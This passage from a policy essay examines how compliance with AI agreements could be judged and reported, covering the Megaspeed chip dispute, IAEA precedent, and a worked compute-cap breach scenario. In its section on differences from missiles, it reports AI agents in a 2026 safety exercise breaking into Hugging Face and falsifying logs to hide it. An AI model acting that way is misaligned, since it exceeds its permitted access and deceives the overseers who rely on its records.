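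The European Union also combines the roles. Under its AI Act, the European Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. The same office supports European AI development and helps represent the EU in international discussions. A panel of independent scientists can send the office a formal alert about a dangerous model, and the Commission must inform a board of member states before using its powers to follow up. The Commission can decline to act on an alert, but it is not the only body that looks for problems.

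### The dispute over diverted chips

A recent American dispute shows how these combined roles can work in practice. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of helping to divert Nvidia chips there. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of such exports, and in November 2026 that it took export laws extremely seriously.

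Caputo and Curi (*Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, 2026) reported that Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held it up each time. They relied on six unnamed people who had heard or been briefed on the discussions. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the rest. But Bessent confirmed the main disagreement on television, saying that the Treasury, State and Defense Departments and the US Trade Representative had for months favoured restricting Megaspeed, but that Commerce "has the pen" (The Korea Times, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, 2026).

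The Commerce Department issued new rules on 16 November. Overseas data centres that serve customers in China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must identify the final users before gaining access to the chips, and sales to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, require more licences. Just before the announcement, Trump told reporters that his team held two views, one of which was that "you don't want to insult China".

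Officials seem to have delayed acting on the evidence more than passing it on, since a highly classified memo about a Megaspeed employee reached Trump in May. But restricting the company would have shown the public that the government took the evidence seriously, so the delay also played down the accusation.

In the arms control cases, negotiators were usually the ones suspected of playing down violations. In the Megaspeed case, Bessent, who was negotiating with China on AI, pressed for action, and the Commerce Department, which regulates and promotes the chip trade, resisted. Lutnick's reported argument was partly diplomatic, that restrictions would start a trade war. Nvidia also argued that selling China less powerful chips kept it dependent on American suppliers. These were respectable reasons for choosing a policy, but they gave Commerce an interest in what officials concluded about Megaspeed.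 Separating negotiators from assessors would not have removed that conflict of interest, because Commerce was not negotiating.

### Who would judge a violation, and who would hear of it

Proposals for checking AI agreements often start from nuclear inspections. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most advanced AI projects. Under the agency's statute, inspectors report suspected noncompliance to the director general, who passes the matter to a Board of Governors representing 35 governments. The board judges whether a state has broken its inspection agreement and reports any breach to all member states and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.

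The agency's technical staff are therefore separate from the board that judges compliance, but the board's members are diplomats. The staff described Iran's breaches in detail in November 2003, while Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Tehran. The board did not formally find Iran in noncompliance until September 2005, and did not report the case to the Security Council until February 2006. Some governments thought the delay gave diplomacy a chance, and Iran did suspend enrichment for part of that time. Whether or not the delay was justified, delegates of governments with an interest in the talks controlled the finding.

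The statute also does not require anyone to report violations to national legislatures. An AI agreement that copied it would leave each parliament dependent on what its own government chose to pass on. A country that wanted its legislature to be told of violations would need a domestic law as well.

Technical proposals deal mainly with the earlier step, detection. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a way to check limits on large training runs. AI chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were working on. Developers would log how they trained each model, and inspectors would check whether the records on a sample of chips matched these logs. Inspectors would also need to track chip sales so that no one could train a model on chips unknown to inspectors. Such a system could produce good evidence, but someone would still have to decide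 whether a missing log meant cheating, a broken machine or a dispute over what the rules required.

Domestic laws go further in specifying who must be told. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model passes 10²⁵ training operations must notify the Commission within two weeks. California's law on advanced models, signed in September 2025, gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, which must send the legislature an anonymised summary every year from 2027. Neither law covers breaches by foreign governments, but they show that legislators can set short deadlines for companies and that a yearly report to a legislature on AI incidents is feasible.

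### The case for acting before there is an agreement

The motives for playing down violations already exist. Trump has said that officials disagreed over whether to insult China, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described the two leaders treating each other warmly while their governments argued about chips. An administration that has presented an understanding on military AI as a major achievement will not want to announce the first breach of it.

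Congress could also create a check more easily before an AI agreement exists, because neither party could know which president would be embarrassed by having to report a violation.

The strongest practical argument for comparable institutions is that they would build expertise, as Paula DeSutter said the reporting duty did. People who can judge compliance can also help write an agreement. Before Shenzhen, someone should have asked what "involved" meant and how either side would know.

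### The case for waiting

The simplest objection is that there is almost nothing to report on. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thought an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". An office without a treaty to judge might turn to speculation, as happened in the April 2019 report, which discussed what Iran might one day do. Its staff would also have to justify their budget, which would give them a reason to keep reporting worrying AI projects abroad.

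Partisan use of compliance reports is a danger, as the 2019 report on Iran showed, and reports on AI may be more exposed to it than reports on missiles were. An AI report could affect trade, tariffs and companies with lobbyists on both sides. Findings against China would please officials who wanted tighter chip controls and displease companies that wanted to sell chips.

A report could also expose secrets. Governments would worry about their satellites and informants, and companies about how they train their models. Triolo thought the incident channel's survival would depend on how both sides protected sensitive information. A classified annex would help protect it, though officials could also use the annex to hide an awkward question.

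Accusations might also end the talks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries could bear. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new chip restrictions could test the détente. But days after the administration issued those restrictions, Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen and, by Bessent's account, reached an understanding. This single episode suggests, though only weakly, that the talks can survive some open conflict.

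The objection is stronger when compliance reports cover incidents. The incident channel is useful only if each government promptly tells the other about accidents. Suppose an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers by mistake. Washington would have good reason to warn Beijing at once, but less if Beijing would publish the warning as proof of a violation. For a similar reason, aviation regulators often protect pilots who report their own errors. A country could therefore leave an accident out of its compliance report unless the other side had concealed it or refused to deal with it.

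These arguments support preparing for a compliance report but not publishing one yet. Congress could decide now who would assess an AI agreement and who would receive the findings, with reporting required only once an agreement took effect. That would cost little and would give the assessors a reason to read drafts of the agreement. The objection about partisan use would remain, because it applies to honest reports as well as slanted ones.

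### What is different from missiles

A government usually builds its own missiles and watches foreign ones with its own satellites, but private companies train the leading American AI models, and much of the evidence about a training run is in their logs. Governments might know where a data centre is and how much electricity it uses without knowing what it is doing. They depend on the companies to tell them, and companies can be mistaken about their own systems. During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters account that VOA cited. Besides the risk that data will be withheld, as when governments could encrypt missile telemetry, AI inspectors may have to consider whether the system under inspection changed its logs.

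The American government was considering a partial remedy that autumn. The Super Intelligence Force's charter reportedly proposed examining whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round their safeguards. Such a rule would give an assessor reports to work from, but it would not require a company to disclose that it had deliberately trained too large a model unless Congress added that requirement.

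When the State Department reports on American conduct in arms control, it is mostly judging other officials. Under an AI agreement, it would be judging American companies that are among the most valuable in the world. A finding that a leading laboratory had broken an international limit could sharply reduce the market value of major technology companies, so any administration would be tempted to ask for more study first.

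**AI can change faster than a yearly report.** If some measure of capability doubles every four months, then after t months it has grown by a factor of

g = 2^(t/4).

A measure that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. A report due on 15 April on the previous calendar year could describe something that happened 15½ months earlier, and by then the measure would have grown almost fifteenfold. Over three years, roughly the delay before the public finding on the Russian missile, it would grow by a factor of 512.

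The arithmetic is only a rough guide, because an eightfold gain on one test does not make a system eight times as dangerous. The more important difference is that a training run can finish within months, and the resulting model is a file that its owner can copy. A state can destroy an illegal missile while inspectors watch, but inspectors could hardly be certain that nobody had kept a copy of a model. A late finding could still justify a penalty, but it would do much less to undo the breach.

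### A hypothetical breach of a compute cap

Suppose that two invented countries, A and B, agree that neither will train an AI model with more than 3 × 10²⁶ operations. On 10 June, A's analysts conclude that a data centre in B has been running about 100,000 advanced chips since 2 March. The number of operations is roughly

C = N × r × u × t,

where N is the number of chips, r is the number of operations each can perform per second, u is the share of that capacity in use, and t is the time in seconds. With 100,000 chips, 10¹⁵ operations per second and 100 days (8.64 million seconds),

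C = 8.64 × 10²⁶ × u.

From the site's electricity use, the analysts estimate that u is between 20 and 40 per cent. At 20 per cent, the site has performed about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, well inside the cap. At 40 per cent, it has performed about 3.5 × 10²⁶ and may have broken the cap, which corresponds to a u of about 35 per cent. The analysts also don't know whether all the chips are training one model. If they are training two equally large models, neither has passed the cap even on the higher estimate.

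On 10 June, then, A has good reason to ask a question but little basis for finding a violation. It also has reason to ask soon. Even at 20 per cent, a single run would pass the cap in late August if it continued, so an early inquiry might prevent a violation.

#### A negotiating office alone

A's negotiating office, which has its next round of talks with B in September, receives the analysis a few days later. It asks B about the site in private, which is a sensible first step, and B answers that the chips are training several smaller models. The office can then ask for logs, which B might supply, settling the matter faster than any public process could. It can also accept the answer without having to tell anyone else that there was a question.

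The office can play down the evidence without suppressing any documents. It can adopt the lower estimate of u, describe the site as an "ambiguity", or ask the analysts for another study that will be ready in October, by which time the run may have finished. The office is less likely to overstate the evidence, but it might exaggerate its certainty in private to win a concession from B on something else.

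#### An annual report

Now suppose a law in A requires a public report every 15 April. The negotiating office knows it will have to account for the June evidence, which makes it more likely to ask B for the logs. The drafters also have ten months to learn more, so they might report a violation with confidence or clear B.

But A's equivalent of Congress may learn nothing until 309 days after the analysts raised the alarm. If capability doubles every four months, it will have grown almost sixfold by then. The drafters can still play down the finding by calling it a "concern", moving the estimate of u into a classified annex or leaving the issue out because A has not formally "raised" it with B. If A's leaders have decided to leave the agreement by April, the drafters will be tempted to exaggerate the finding instead. They could do so using only correct figures, by printing the 40 per cent estimate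 and leaving out the lower one.

#### A separate assessor with 15 days to notify

In the last version, a separate office must notify the legislature within 15 days. If the 15 days ran from a formal determination of a breach, as in the 2017 American law on the Russian missile, the assessor could delay notification indefinitely by not making that determination. The assessor could honestly say that the evidence was too weak to make it.

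If the deadline is counted from when the analysts report a serious question, the notice is due on 25 June. That leaves about two months before a single run at the lower rate would pass the cap. The legislature can press the government to ask for logs, and A's negotiators can tell B that they cannot drop the matter.

The risk of overstatement is highest here. The notice would give legislators an early estimate before B had answered, and that estimate might be wrong by a factor of two. A leak that B had "broken the AI treaty" could lead to sanctions over two lawful training runs. The supposed Soviet lasers of 1975 were a comparable false alarm. The assessor could reduce this risk by stating separately how sure the analysts were about the number of chips, the rate of use and whether there was one run or two. The notice would also have to state that it was not yet a finding.

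The assessor could also play down evidence. If A's president appoints the head of the office and can dismiss them, the head may decide that an uncertain estimate does not yet raise a "serious" question.

| Arrangement in A | When the legislature must hear | Easiest way to mute | Easiest way to overstate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating office alone | Never | Accept B's answer and close the matter | Claim more certainty in private talks |
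| Annual report | 15 April next year | Use vague wording or the classified annex | Publish only the higher estimate |
| Separate assessor, 15 days from a serious question | 25 June | Decide the question is not serious | Let an early estimate pass for a finding |

A second deadline would help with the weaknesses of the 15-day notice. The assessor could privately notify a few legislative committees by 25 June, then have until late August to give them a graded judgement that included B's explanation. The annual report could still publish the result, and a false alarm would probably have been cleared up by then. B would have little reason to complain about a private notice that left it time to answer, but A's government would have less room to drop the question in exchange for something else.

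The result may be different if the data centre belongs to a company in A. The assessor could get the logs under domestic law within days, so the evidence would be much better. But the company might employ thousands of voters and supply A's own army, so the legislators who received the notice might want to protect it as much as the president did. B would have no right to see the notice unless the agreement gave it that right, and A would be unlikely to share it voluntarily. The agreement would deal with this if it required each country to send the other the same notice it sent its own legislature, although A might then be more reluctant to treat any question about its own companies as serious.
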